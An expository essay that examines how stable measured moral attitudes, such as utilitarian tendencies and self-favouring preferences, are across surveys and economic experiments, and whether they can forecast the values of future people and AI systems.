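# How stable moral attitudes are in populations, and whether they can forecast the values of future people and AI systems

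## What is being forecast, and the terms needed

Social surveys have recorded people's moral attitudes for several decades, and some philosophers and forecasters now use those attitudes to guess what people and machines will value in the future. In its simplest form, the argument is that few people are utilitarians and most favour themselves and their families, that both have been true for a long time, and that future agents, human or artificial, will therefore be much the same. Utilitarians think that one ought to do whatever produces the most total well-being, counting everyone equally.

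People who hope to influence the long-run future want such forecasts because, as *Predicting what future people value* explains, the value of what later generations create depends heavily on what they care about (the philosopher John Danaher named the systematic study of how values may change "axiological futurism"). People also make the same inference when arguing about unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals do not match human preferences. One side argues that such systems could easily be as utilitarian as humans, because humans are not very utilitarian.

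Both premises have some support, but the evidence for favouritism is stronger. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) write in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that utilitarians "have never constituted more than a tiny minority", but only in passing and without a count. Jeremy Bentham introduced the doctrine only in the eighteenth century, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism* describes earlier positions that resemble it, and there were no opinion surveys for most of the time since. On favouritism, Caviola and Greene write in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that people favour their own group even when groups are based on something as arbitrary as colour preference, that the tendency generally appears early in childhood, and that other primates share it. They consider it partly innate, though culture can change it. An innate tendency will probably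 persist among biological humans, but this gives no direct reason to expect it in an AI system, which has no primate ancestors.

### Moral theories, and the two parts of utilitarian thinking

Rival moral theories often recommend the same act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of someone who plainly needs help. A utilitarian would help because that maximizes well-being, a deontologist because a moral rule calls for it, and a virtue ethicist because helping is charitable. Someone who watched all three could not tell from their behaviour which theory each one held.

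Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, and utilitarianism is its best-known form. Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however much good they would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* retells the standard illustration, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. If the killing has no other consequences, consequentialism requires it and deontology forbids it. Deontologists also commonly allow people to favour their own, so a parent may save their own child instead of two children of strangers. Virtue ethicists start from character. They treat virtues such as honesty and charity as basic, and resist defining them as traits that produce good results or keep a person dutiful.

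The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims. One is that the total of good matters rather than the average per person; another is that the good of all people or sentient beings counts, not just that of the agent or the agent's society. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. The share of people who count as utilitarians therefore depends on which claims a researcher requires them to accept. Kahane and colleagues doubt that more than a few nonphilosophers, if any, accept all of them, but according to Caviola and Greene, most people agree that more happiness and less suffering would be good.

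Psychologists now mostly measure utilitarian tendencies in ordinary people by degree, rather than sorting people into utilitarians and others. Kahane and colleagues distinguish two of these tendencies, both of which a consistent utilitarian accepts. Instrumental harm is a willingness to harm some people as a means to a greater good for others. Impartial beneficence is giving strangers' well-being the same weight as one's own and one's family's.

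This separation explains why people with psychopathic traits kept giving the "utilitarian" answer to sacrificial dilemmas, even though utilitarianism is about caring equally for everyone. Researchers had long measured utilitarian thinking with these dilemmas, which are hypothetical cases in which one person can be sacrificed to save several. In the most famous, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Kahane and colleagues argue that the dilemmas measure almost only instrumental harm. In the general population, they found that the two tendencies were independent, and that people with more empathic concern scored higher on beneficence and lower on harm. Among moral philosophers, the two were closely correlated.

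Their questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, has nine statements that people rate from 1 to 7. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* describes five of them as concerning beneficence and four as concerning harm. Researchers can also compute one overall score, but it can mislead because people with opposite views can get similar scores. Someone who answers 7 to every beneficence item and 1 to every harm item averages 4.3, and someone with the opposite answers averages 3.7. Both would be classed as moderately utilitarian, though they would do very different things with power.

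### Three things called selfish

The other half of the inference, that people mostly favour themselves, runs together a theory, a kind of desire and a kind of conduct.

Ethical egoism is the theory that each person ought to pursue their own interest. Like utilitarianism, it looks only at consequences, but it counts only those for the person acting. A self-regarding preference is a desire for good things for oneself rather than for people in general. Philosophers usually define this narrowly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) excludes any desire for someone else's welfare. For forecasting how people will use their resources, it makes more sense to include desires for the welfare of family and friends, because money spent on one's own children does not reach strangers either. Selfish behaviour is putting one's own interest ahead of other people's.

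Household budgets are fair evidence about self-regarding preferences but very poor evidence about how many people accept egoism. An ethical egoist may keep promises and help neighbours because others would stop cooperating with someone who didn't. A convinced utilitarian may live comfortably and give little away; Kahane and colleagues note that even avowed utilitarians admit they fall short of the ideal. And a deontologist can spend nearly everything on their family, since their theory permits it.

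Psychological egoism is the descriptive thesis that everyone ultimately aims only at their own welfare. The *Egoism* entry challenges it by contrasting a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. A defender can insist that each soldier did what he most wanted, but then every deliberate act is "selfish" and no observation could count against the thesis. The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a weaker version, predominant egoism, on which people rarely act unselfishly, and typically do so only when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when the beneficiaries are friends, family or favourite causes. This version is more useful here because it is an empirical claim that could be true in one century and false in the next.

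### Stable totals and stable people

"This has long been so" can also mean two things. Aggregate stability means that the shares holding each view in a population stay the same. Individual stability means that the same person gives the same answer over time, or keeps the same rank among others. Here is an invented population of 1,000 people, surveyed twice, ten years apart:

| | Utilitarian at second survey | Not utilitarian at second survey | Total at first survey |
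|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian at first survey | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not utilitarian at first survey | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total at second survey | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Utilitarians make up 10% both times, even though 120 people have switched and most of the original utilitarians are no longer utilitarians. Someone who saw only the totals would miss these changes.

This happens in real electorates. Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, observe that polls during an American election campaign typically find about 5% of voters undecided, but that repeated interviews with the same voters show it is not always the same 5%. The Pew Research Center, in *Voters Rarely Switch Parties, but Recent Shifts Further Educational, Racial Divergence*, followed 11,077 registered voters from 2018. Two years later, about 9% of each party's supporters had moved to the other party, and neither party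 came out ahead (as quoted on the website beSpacific). Some apparent switching is measurement error, however. Hillygus and Snell cite a reanalysis of early American panels in which much of the instability came from unreliable survey questions, so a few of the 120 switchers might have ticked a different box without changing their minds.

The difference matters for forecasting because a flat total can rest on a balance of flows. In the table, 60% of utilitarians leave between surveys and 6.7% of everyone else joins. The share stays put when leavers equal joiners, which happens at

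share = joining rate ÷ (joining rate + leaving rate) = 0.067 ÷ 0.667 = 10%.

Now let the joining rate double. By the next survey 40 utilitarians have stayed and 120 people have joined, so the share is already 16%, on its way to about 18%. Compare a population of 100 lifelong utilitarians and 900 lifelong opponents. It would have produced the same flat line in the first two surveys, and its total could move only as people died and others replaced them. (The reverse also happens: if everyone moves up one point on a seven-point scale, each person keeps their rank while the average shifts.)

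Researchers sort the sources of change into three kinds, which *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) illustrates. An age effect comes with growing older, as when an activist drifts away from radical politics after acquiring wealth they could lose. A period effect comes from events that affect everyone at once, such as a war that changes how all age groups see the armed forces. A cohort effect is a lasting difference due to when people were born, such as the Great Depression's influence on the outlook of those who grew up during it. Cohort replacement is the change in a population's views as older generations die and younger ones with different views take their place, which can transform a society even if no adult ever changes their mind.

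### What the inference needs

To get from today's attitudes to the values of future agents, four things have to hold, at least roughly:

1. Measurement: the survey measures what would guide action.
2. Persistence: the distribution of views lasts as people age and die.
3. Transmission: future agents acquire their values in a way that preserves the distribution.
4. Influence: power and resources are spread roughly by headcount.

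How much moral attitudes can change before a forecast fails depends on how precise the forecast is. If the number of utilitarians doubled, a forecast that they will still be a minority could still be right, but a forecast that they will direct about 4% of the world's resources would be wrong.

Measured support for utilitarianism depends on how the question is asked. Caviola and Greene report a study in which 31% of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge by hand, and 59% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by hitting a switch. The same number of people die and are saved in both cases, so either figure would reflect a detail of the story if a forecaster used it as "the utilitarian share". Asking about principles directly doesn't solve this problem. Kahane and colleagues point out that people who endorse the utilitarian principle in the abstract may still judge actual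 cases by rights and duties, and that laypeople who accept utilitarian principles do not tend to reject the opposing ones.

Whether views persist depends on how people come to hold them. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey contrast a "settled dispositions" model, in which beliefs form in youth and then remain stable, with an "active updating" model, in which adults keep revising them. If the settled model is right, a forecaster should look at today's young adults and largely ignore the population average. Even the young are a weak guide under the updating model, because their views will respond to events nobody has foreseen.

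Differences between present and future agents weaken a forecast most when they affect how values are transmitted. An AI system has whatever values its training produces, whereas a child picks up values from a family and a society. Competition may also favor some values over others. *Predicting what future people value* cites work by Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom on how compassionate values could lose out to more competitive ones, for instance in a race to colonize space. The same post treats value lock-in, in which agents with one set of values keep control indefinitely, as probably the most likely way for future values to stay close to present ones. But lock-in would preserve the values of whoever was in control at the time, which may not resemble the mix in the population.

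That leaves influence, which a formula makes easier to think about. Divide the population into groups. Let wₖ be the influence weight of group k, meaning its share of all resources or power, and let sₖ be the share of that group holding the view in question. The influence-weighted share is

S = Σ wₖ × sₖ

with the weights adding up to 1. Take an invented society with two groups:

| Group | Share of people | Influence weight | Share holding the view |
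|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 20% |

By headcount, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% of people hold the view. Weighted by influence, the figure is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%, more than three times as high, even though no one's views have changed. The 9-point gap equals group B's share of influence minus its share of the population (60% − 10% = 50 points), multiplied by the difference in how common the view is in the two groups (20% − 2% = 18 points). If either difference were zero, there would be no gap, so unequal influence doesn't bias a headcount forecast when the view is equally common in both groups.

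The formula is crude because it treats members of a group as equally influential and counts a view as either held or not held. It also assumes that influence adds up, which is reasonable for private spending but wrong for a majority vote, where a view with 12.8% of the influence may have no effect on the result. The formula can still show how new agents would change S. Suppose AI systems come to hold half of all influence and the two human groups keep their relative positions in the other half. The humans would then contribute 6.4 points to S. The AI systems would contribute between 0 and 50, depending on what share of their influence lies with systems that hold the view. Surveys of humans don't measure that share.

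## Surveys of utilitarian views among philosophers and the public

A forecaster needs to know how common the view is within each group to estimate an influence-weighted share. Professional philosophers are the easiest group to ask, since they can report which theories they hold. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked them in the PhilPapers Surveys of 2009 and 2020. Few other people could say whether they are consequentialists, so psychologists give them dilemmas or short moral statements and infer their views from the answers.

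### What philosophers say they accept

In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers emailed a survey to 7,685 philosophers, mostly faculty members in six English-speaking countries, plus others elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed it. One of the 40 main questions was about normative ethics. Respondents could accept or lean toward a theory, and could endorse more than one.

| Theory | Endorse it, alone or with others | Endorse it alone |
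|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

Another 18.2% gave some other answer. Consequentialism comes last in the first column and second in the next because deontologists were more likely to endorse another theory as well. Consequentialism and deontology conflict over whether a surgeon may kill one person to save five patients, so nobody can accept both in full. It is hard to know what people who endorsed both meant, but perhaps they think each theory captures part of morality. The lower figure, 21.4%, is the better estimate of how many philosophers would let consequences settle every moral question, though even that includes people who only lean toward consequentialism.

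An unknown fraction of these consequentialists are utilitarians. The survey had no separate option for utilitarianism, and a consequentialist can hold that fairness matters in itself, alongside well-being. A further question, which only some respondents answered, gives a rough upper limit on the share of classical utilitarians. Bentham and Mill identified well-being with pleasure, and 12.7% of the philosophers who answered chose hedonism about well-being. The limit doesn't apply to modern utilitarians, who needn't be hedonists. More than half of respondents to the question (53.2%) chose an "objective list", the view that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

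The survey also included two trolley cases. In the first, a bystander can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. 63.4% of philosophers thought one ought to switch it, 13.3% disagreed, and the rest gave other answers. In the footbridge case, where saving the five requires pushing a man in front of the trolley, 22.0% would push him and 56.0% would not. Consequentialists were more likely to push, but the correlation was only 0.42. Since 532 respondents endorsed consequentialism and 382 chose to push, at least 150 consequentialists did not choose to push, although their theory seems to require it. Some may be rule consequentialists, who judge an act by whether it follows rules that do good when widely obeyed. Others may find the theory more convincing than this implication.

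More than three quarters of the philosophers never completed the survey, and those who did were not typical. Men were over-represented, as were specialists in metaphysics and epistemology, whose share of the respondents was 1.54 times their share of the target population. Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and specialization by weighting. On specialization alone, each metaphysician or epistemologist would count for 1 ÷ 1.54, or about 0.65 of a person, while people in under-represented fields would count for more than one. This changed little. Consequentialism fell from 29.8% to 28.7% and virtue ethics rose from 36.1% to 38.3%. (The uncorrected figures are slightly lower than those in the table because they count people who skipped the question.)

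Weighting can only correct for characteristics the researchers could look up. If consequentialists are more likely to respond than other philosophers in the same field, the weighted figure will still be too high. If only 17% of non-respondents were consequentialists, for example, the figure for the whole profession would be about 0.23 × 30.6% + 0.77 × 17% = 20%, well below the published one.

The result also depends on how the group is defined. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, where philosophers were a little less likely to be consequentialists, so a different mix of countries would have given a different overall share. Bourget and Chalmers accept in *Editors' thoughts* that it is reasonable to complain that their questions favoured certain philosophical traditions, and they agree that the answer options often overlapped or left views out.

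### How the answers moved between 2009 and 2020

The 2009 survey covered 931 philosophers in 99 departments. Its raw percentages are not directly comparable with those of 2020, partly because the later form made it easier to endorse several answers, which lowers the share choosing any given answer alone. Bourget and Chalmers therefore compare each answer's relative strength, which is the percentage of respondents who endorse it alone minus the average percentage across all the answers. An answer's "swing" is its relative strength in 2020 minus that in 2009.

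Here is the calculation for people who took part both times:

| Theory | 2009 | Relative strength | 2020 | Relative strength | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | +6.7 | 23.7% | +2.6 | −4.0 |
| Deontology | 22.8% | +0.1 | 20.8% | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | −6.7 | 18.7% | −2.4 | +4.4 |
| Average | 22.7% | | 21.1% | | |

Support for consequentialism fell by 5.7 points, while support for the three theories fell by 1.7 points on average, so about 4 points of the drop are specific to consequentialism. The published percentages differ by multiples of about 0.3 points, which implies a group of roughly 340 people. On that estimate, the number who endorsed consequentialism alone fell from about 99 to about 80.

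Across all 30 repeated questions, most swings among these people were below 2 points. Bourget and Chalmers think this tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers do not often change their views. But a swing is a net figure, so it can hide changes that cancel out, which weakens the inference. In the previous section's invented population, 120 of 1,000 people switched sides, and the swing would have been zero. The drop in consequentialism shows only that at least about 19 people stopped endorsing it exclusively, since 60 could have stopped while 41 started.

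The largest swing in this group was 5.9 points toward not switching the trolley, which may reflect a change to the questionnaire rather than a move away from utilitarian thinking. The footbridge case was new in 2020, and philosophers who saw it before the switch case were about 12 points less likely to switch than those who saw it afterwards, apparently because people who had just refused to push a man then hesitated to redirect a trolley at one. If about half of the 2020 respondents saw the footbridge case first, the order effect would add about 6 points to the share who refuse to switch. Among repeat respondents who gave a definite answer, that share rose by 6 points, from 7.7% to 13.7%, so the order effect could account for the entire swing.

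The swing against consequentialism doesn't have the same explanation. Bourget and Chalmers tested whether people answered the normative ethics question differently depending on whether it came before or after the footbridge case, and found no significant effect. The swing could still be partly chance, since they compared many answers and a few would move by several points anyway.

In departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, the share endorsing consequentialism alone fell from 23.6% to 21.3%. The balance of views there barely moved, with a swing of about half a point, though people who answered both surveys drifted away from consequentialism. Younger philosophers may have offset this drift, but the repeat respondents were also unusually consequentialist at the start and were not a random sample.

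Views on particular practices may be changing faster than views on ethical theory. The answer most strongly associated with being younger was that it is wrong to eat any animal products (a correlation of 0.27 with year of birth). None of the three ethical theories appears in the published list of strong correlations with age. Forecasts based only on the theories could miss a change in philosophers' views on the treatment of animals, an issue that matters a great deal to most utilitarians.

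### Trolley cases around the world

The largest body of evidence on the public comes from the Moral Machine, a website designed mainly to study the ethics of self-driving cars. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) uses responses from the site's "Classic" mode, in which visitors saw three trolley cases in random order and chose what a man in blue should do in each. About 70,000 people answered between June 2017 and March 2019, with at least 200 in each of the 42 countries.

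Two of the cases were Switch and Footbridge. In the third, Loop, the man can redirect the trolley to a track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. As in Switch, he doesn't have to touch anyone, but the worker's death is what saves the others, as in Footbridge. Averaged over countries, 81% of respondents would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries.

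This ordering is evidence against widespread utilitarianism. One person dies and five live in each case, so someone who cared only about the number of deaths would answer all three alike. Because the same website visitors answered both Switch and Footbridge, the averages imply that at least 81 − 51 = 30% of them would sacrifice someone by redirecting a trolley but not by pushing. Among philosophers, the corresponding gap is 41 points. At most 51% of the website's visitors gave the utilitarian answer every time, and many of them may have had non-utilitarian reasons.

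Levels of approval differed between countries much more than the order of the dilemmas did. Differences due only to chance should shrink as samples grow, and Awad and colleagues found that they did for the gap between Switch and Loop. But for the gap between Loop and Footbridge, countries with larger samples differed more, which suggests that culture strongly affects whether people approve of the push. People in the United States were among the most willing in the West to sacrifice one person to save others, and people in China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia. Earlier studies that compared only these countries may therefore have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

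To explain these differences, Awad and colleagues focused on relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Its correlation with willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 in Switch and 0.64 in Footbridge, and it held after they controlled for national income, religiosity and individualism. They suggest that people who approve of such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger problem for them where friends are hard to replace. If that is right, approval could rise as societies become more mobile, without anyone caring more about strangers. But the study compared countries at one time, so it doesn't show that approval changes with mobility within a country.

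Visitors to the site chose to be there, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. This probably affects the levels more than the order. The 51% who would push is high. Even if philosophers who gave other answers are left out, only 28% of them would push, so a researcher who took the footbridge as a test for utilitarianism would conclude that it is almost twice as common among visitors to a website about self-driving cars as among people who teach philosophy. (Awad and colleagues note that the figure fits other evidence of greater acceptance among people born after 1990.)

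Bago and colleagues (2022) later ran a test in 45 countries, organized through many laboratories instead of one website. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, people in all 45 countries favoured the utilitarian answer more strongly in Switch than in Footbridge. Loop's place in the order is less certain. Awad and colleagues cite an earlier project in 19 countries, in which people preferred Switch to Loop by a statistically significant margin in only 11, though many of the samples were small.

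Findings about particular countries have been less reliable. In one comparison that Awad and colleagues describe, Russians were less willing to sacrifice one person to save others than people from English-speaking countries were, but a larger comparison of Russians with Americans did not find this difference. According to an earlier review of 14 studies, quoted in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, the evidence on cultural variation was limited and "rather mixed". The later, larger studies make it fairly clear that willingness varies between countries, but they give less reason to trust the exact figure for any one country.

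### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Kahane and colleagues built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to cover impartial beneficence as well, which trolley cases miss because they involve only strangers and cost the person deciding nothing. Its nine statements, shortened here, are:

| Statement | Component |
|---|---|
| One must sacrifice a leg if nothing else will save another person's life in an emergency | Impartial beneficence |
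| We should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure | Impartial beneficence |
| People should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them | Impartial beneficence |
| Failing to help someone is as wrong as actively harming them | Impartial beneficence |
| It is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could do much good elsewhere | Impartial beneficence |
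| It is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others | Instrumental harm |
| Brief, limited political oppression is justified if nothing else will secure people's overall well-being | Instrumental harm |
| It is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds | Instrumental harm |
| Innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall | Instrumental harm |

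Agreeing with any single statement doesn't show that someone is a utilitarian. Three of the beneficence statements concern self-sacrifice, which many religions also praise, and Kahane and colleagues found that more religious people scored higher on the beneficence component. In the harm statement about collateral damage, the deaths are a side effect. Someone could accept that statement but reject the first harm statement because they think it is always wrong to use a person as a means, but sometimes acceptable to cause unintended deaths. The torture statement is only about whether torture is permissible, and it involves hundreds of lives at stake. Kahane and colleagues point out that many non-utilitarians would harm an innocent person to prevent a catastrophe.

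The researchers began with 94 statements and had 11 moral philosophers review them, including the utilitarian Peter Singer. They then gave 960 people, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, a revised set of 77 statements. Using factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, they found four groups. The scale leaves out two of these groups. One is about rejecting traditional morality, and it was left out because libertarians and many defenders of individual rights reject traditional morality too. The other is about lying and breaking promises. A strict utilitarian would break a promise whenever this did more good, but the scale doesn't ask about promises, so even someone with the highest possible score might not be a strict utilitarian.

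The correlation between the two components was 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282 people. At 0.14, one component accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other (0.14 squared), so whether someone would give away a kidney is almost no help in predicting whether they would accept torture. Among 81 moral philosophers, the correlation was 0.75, so one component accounted for about 56% of the variation in the other.

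Part of this contrast comes from how Kahane and colleagues recruited the philosophers. They deliberately approached groups with utilitarian leanings, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and groups opposed to utilitarianism, such as the Anscombe Bioethics Centre. Combining people who score high on both components with people who score low on both produces a strong correlation, even if the components are less closely related among philosophers in between. More than half of the 81 participants were graduate students. The correlation across the profession may be lower than 0.75, though it is probably well above 0.14.

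It isn't clear whether studying philosophy makes people more consistent. The correlation was about as strong among the graduate students (0.74) as among more senior philosophers (0.78). Either the effect comes early in training, or people who already connect the two ideas are more likely to take up moral philosophy. This matters for forecasts about people who have reflected more on their values, because if training leads people to connect the two ideas, more reflection might lead more people either to accept both or to reject both.

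Among the public, average scores were below the midpoint of 4 on both components. In the two samples, 28% and 26% of participants scored above the midpoint overall. Kahane and colleagues would call someone significantly utilitarian at a score of 5 or more, which 5% and 4% reached. The participants had volunteered for paid online tasks and about 80% had attended college, so these percentages may not hold for any national population.

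### Why no survey gives the share of utilitarians

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, a researcher who uses only sacrificial dilemmas finds that 300 accept instrumental harm and reports that 30% are utilitarian. A second researcher asks only about duties to strangers, finds that 350 accept impartial beneficence, and reports 35%. A utilitarian has to accept both. If the two components are independent, 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.35 = 105 people do, or 10.5%.

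The two researchers couldn't have worked out from their totals how many people accept both harm and beneficence. The number could be anywhere from zero, if the two groups don't overlap, to 300, if everyone who accepts harm also accepts beneficence. To find out, someone has to ask the same people both sets of questions.

Requiring people to favor maximizing total well-being would reduce the number again. The previous section described utilitarians this way, and on this view it is better, other things being equal, for additional happy people to exist. Suppose one policy leads to 1,000 people with a well-being of 10 each, and another to 1,500 people with 8 each. Total utilitarians choose the second because its total is higher (12,000 against 10,000), even though its average is lower (8 against 10). Many people who would give a kidney to a stranger might see no reason to bring about extra lives.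 If 40% of the 105 agree with the total view, 42 are left, or about 4% of the population.

Neither the Oxford scale nor the PhilPapers Survey has a question about this. The gap matters little for predicting how people will vote on hospital budgets, but it matters a lot for the long-run future, because anyone who could settle other planets or create digital minds would have to decide how many people there should be. A total utilitarian and an average utilitarian might give the same answers on all nine items of the scale but populate a galaxy very differently.

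The choice of requirements also changes the results with real data. In their second sample, Kahane and colleagues put 50 of 282 people (18%) in a group they called "utilitarians" for convenience, because these people scored high on both beneficence and instrumental harm. This share is probably too high. Their group sizes imply that 34% were above the midpoint on instrumental harm, but they report 24% elsewhere, perhaps because the "high" groups included people exactly at the midpoint. Requiring an overall score of at least 5 lowers the share to 4%, though a high score on one component can still make up for a low score on the other. In the same sample, 16% scored at least 5 on beneficence and 5% did on instrumental harm. If the two components were fully independent, only 0.8% would score at least 5 on both.

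Asking people directly would not show which figure is right, because people can accept the theory in the abstract without applying it. When Kahane and colleagues showed this sample a full statement of utilitarianism, including its demand that one's own family never count for more than strangers, agreement with it correlated at only 0.35 with scores on the scale. Among philosophers, the correlation between their descriptions of their own views and their scores was much higher, at 0.76.

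### How much the question changes the answer

Most trolley studies ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person. Utilitarianism says that it is required. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, varied this one word and found that support for switching the trolley fell by about half. They then changed what was on the tracks:

| Main track | Side track | Question | Agree |
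|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | One person | Is switching acceptable? | 70% |
| Five people | One person | Is switching required? | 36% |
| Five people | Nobody | Is switching required? | 92% |
| One person | One person | Is switching acceptable? | 28% |
| One painting | One painting | Is switching acceptable? | 60% |

A classical utilitarian would agree in every row. Trading one life for another leaves the total unchanged, so it should be acceptable, but most people thought it was not. The third row rules out a simple dislike of calling anything morally required as the explanation. Each experiment had only 100 American participants, split between two versions, so any one figure could be off by about 13 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 70% to 36%, and Sheskin and Baumard found 36% again when they asked a new group.

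This makes other surveys harder to interpret. Bourget and Chalmers asked what one "ought" to do, and the Moral Machine's visitors decided what the man "should" do. Some people may have taken these words to mean that switching is a duty, and others that it is permissible. The Oxford scale mixes the two, describing torture as "permissible" but some civilian deaths as "necessary".

People's answers also depend on the details of the dilemma. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 dilemmas from earlier research so that they differed in controlled ways. Answers depended on whether the agent used physical force, who benefited, whether the death was avoidable and whether the agent intended it, and these factors interacted. Earlier work they cite found that answers also varied with a dilemma's length, its style and the form of the question. Kahane and colleagues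 cite evidence that people approve of a sacrifice more readily when they would benefit or when it would save members of their own group, which is close to the opposite of impartiality.

Changing the setting can reverse a result. In the standard trolley story, judgments depend partly on the role of the person who acts. When Gold, Pulford and Colman moved the same choice to a more familiar setting in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), the role had the opposite effect. A reversal is a bigger problem for forecasting than a change in overall approval rates, because future people will mostly face choices about budgets, laws and machines rather than trolleys.

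Defenders of these surveys can reply that comparisons are more reliable than levels. A finding that 51% of people would push a man off a bridge should not be treated as exact, but people in every country Awad and colleagues studied were less willing to push than to pull a switch, and Bago and colleagues found the same in the countries they studied. Kahane and colleagues also found little or no connection between the two components in either of their public samples. If the wording of a question inflates the answers by the same amount every time, the error cancels out when a researcher subtracts one year's result from another's.

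The reply works only if the error stays the same. The same people answered an identically worded PhilPapers question about switching in 2009 and 2020, but a new question elsewhere in the survey may have produced all of the apparent change. To measure a trend, researchers have to keep the wording, the order and the neighbouring questions fixed, or show respondents the questions in different orders and compare only those who saw the same order. The Moral Machine does this by randomising the order of its three cases. Comparisons between countries also need accurate translations, since answers about what is "acceptable" and what is "required" differed by 34 points even within a single language.

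## Experiments and giving records on self-regarding behaviour

People can agree with a survey statement about donating a kidney without giving anything up. Economists therefore give people real money and record how they divide it. The results help test the premise that most people favour themselves. They also show by how much, which matters for predicting what people will do with their resources.

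### The dictator game

In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. The stranger has no say, so someone who cares only about their own money would keep everything. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of these experiments, people gave away about 28% of the money on average, and about 36% gave nothing.

Most people in this setting favoured themselves, since the average dictator kept more than 70%, but nearly two thirds gave something, so most did not care only about themselves.

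The standard dictator game can't identify utilitarians, however. If two people divide $10, the total is the same whatever the dictator does, so someone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer one split to another. A utilitarian might keep all the money and send it to somebody poorer than a fellow student.

### Changing the price of giving

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, got around this by varying the cost of giving. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and another student under eight budgets (eleven in the last session). A token was worth between 1 and 4 points, and could be worth more to one student than to the other. Each point paid 10 cents, and the experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision per student.

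In one of the decisions, a student has 40 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 3 points if passed on. What the student should do depends on what they want:

| Aim | Tokens passed | Own points | Other's points | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most for oneself | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Equal payoffs | 10 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Largest total | 40 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

In the second decision, the values are reversed, so that a token is worth 3 points if kept and 1 if passed. The student who wants the largest total now keeps all 40 tokens, as a selfish student would, so a researcher could tell the two apart only from the first decision. On average, the students passed 12.8 tokens in the first decision and 8.0 in the second.

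Andreoni and Miller checked that these choices were consistent before fitting a formula to them. Their main test was the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, the "GARP" of the title. Under this rule, a student who chose split A when B was available should not choose B under another budget when they could have had A with something to spare. The rule also covers longer chains of choices. Eighteen students broke this rule or one of two related ones, but only three did so by more than a small margin. Of simulated students who chose at random under the eight budgets, 78% broke all three rules.

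A single formula can therefore describe what nearly every student seemed to want. Let x be a student's own payoff and y the other person's. The value the student places on the outcome is

U = [a × x^ρ + (1 − a) × y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number a is the weight the student puts on their own payoff. A completely selfish person has a = 1, and someone who counts both people equally has a = ½. The number ρ (rho) measures how willing the student is to accept unequal payoffs for the sake of a larger total. With a = ½ and ρ = 1, only the total counts. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, the student cares more about whoever gets less, and ends up choosing equal payoffs.

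One group of students came close to maximizing the total without quite doing so. Andreoni and Miller's estimates for them were a = 0.576 and ρ = 0.669. In the 40-token decision above, keeping everything gives such a student

U = [0.576 × 40^0.669]^(1/0.669) ≈ 17.5

Splitting the points equally gives a U of 30, and passing every token gives about 33.3. U is highest, at about 37.5, when the student keeps roughly 8.6 tokens and passes the other 31.4, which gives the stranger 94 points. The student puts more weight on their own points than on the stranger's, but still passes most of the tokens because each is worth three times as much to the stranger. If kept tokens were worth three points and passed tokens one, the student would keep about 38 of the 40.

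Andreoni and Miller then sorted the students into types. Some fitted a type exactly, and the researchers assigned everyone else to the nearest one:

| Type | Exact fit | Nearest fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 22.7% | 24.4% | 47.2% |
| Equal payoffs | 14.2% | 16.2% | 30.4% |
| Largest total | 6.2% | 16.2% | 22.4% |

The last figure does not mean that 22.4% of the students were utilitarians. The formula for students in the "nearest fit" column predicts that they keep 72% of the tokens when a token is worth the same to both people. Even among the 11 students who fitted exactly, six kept everything whenever giving left the total unchanged. That is compatible with maximizing the total, but it suggests that they favoured themselves whenever doing so did not reduce the total.

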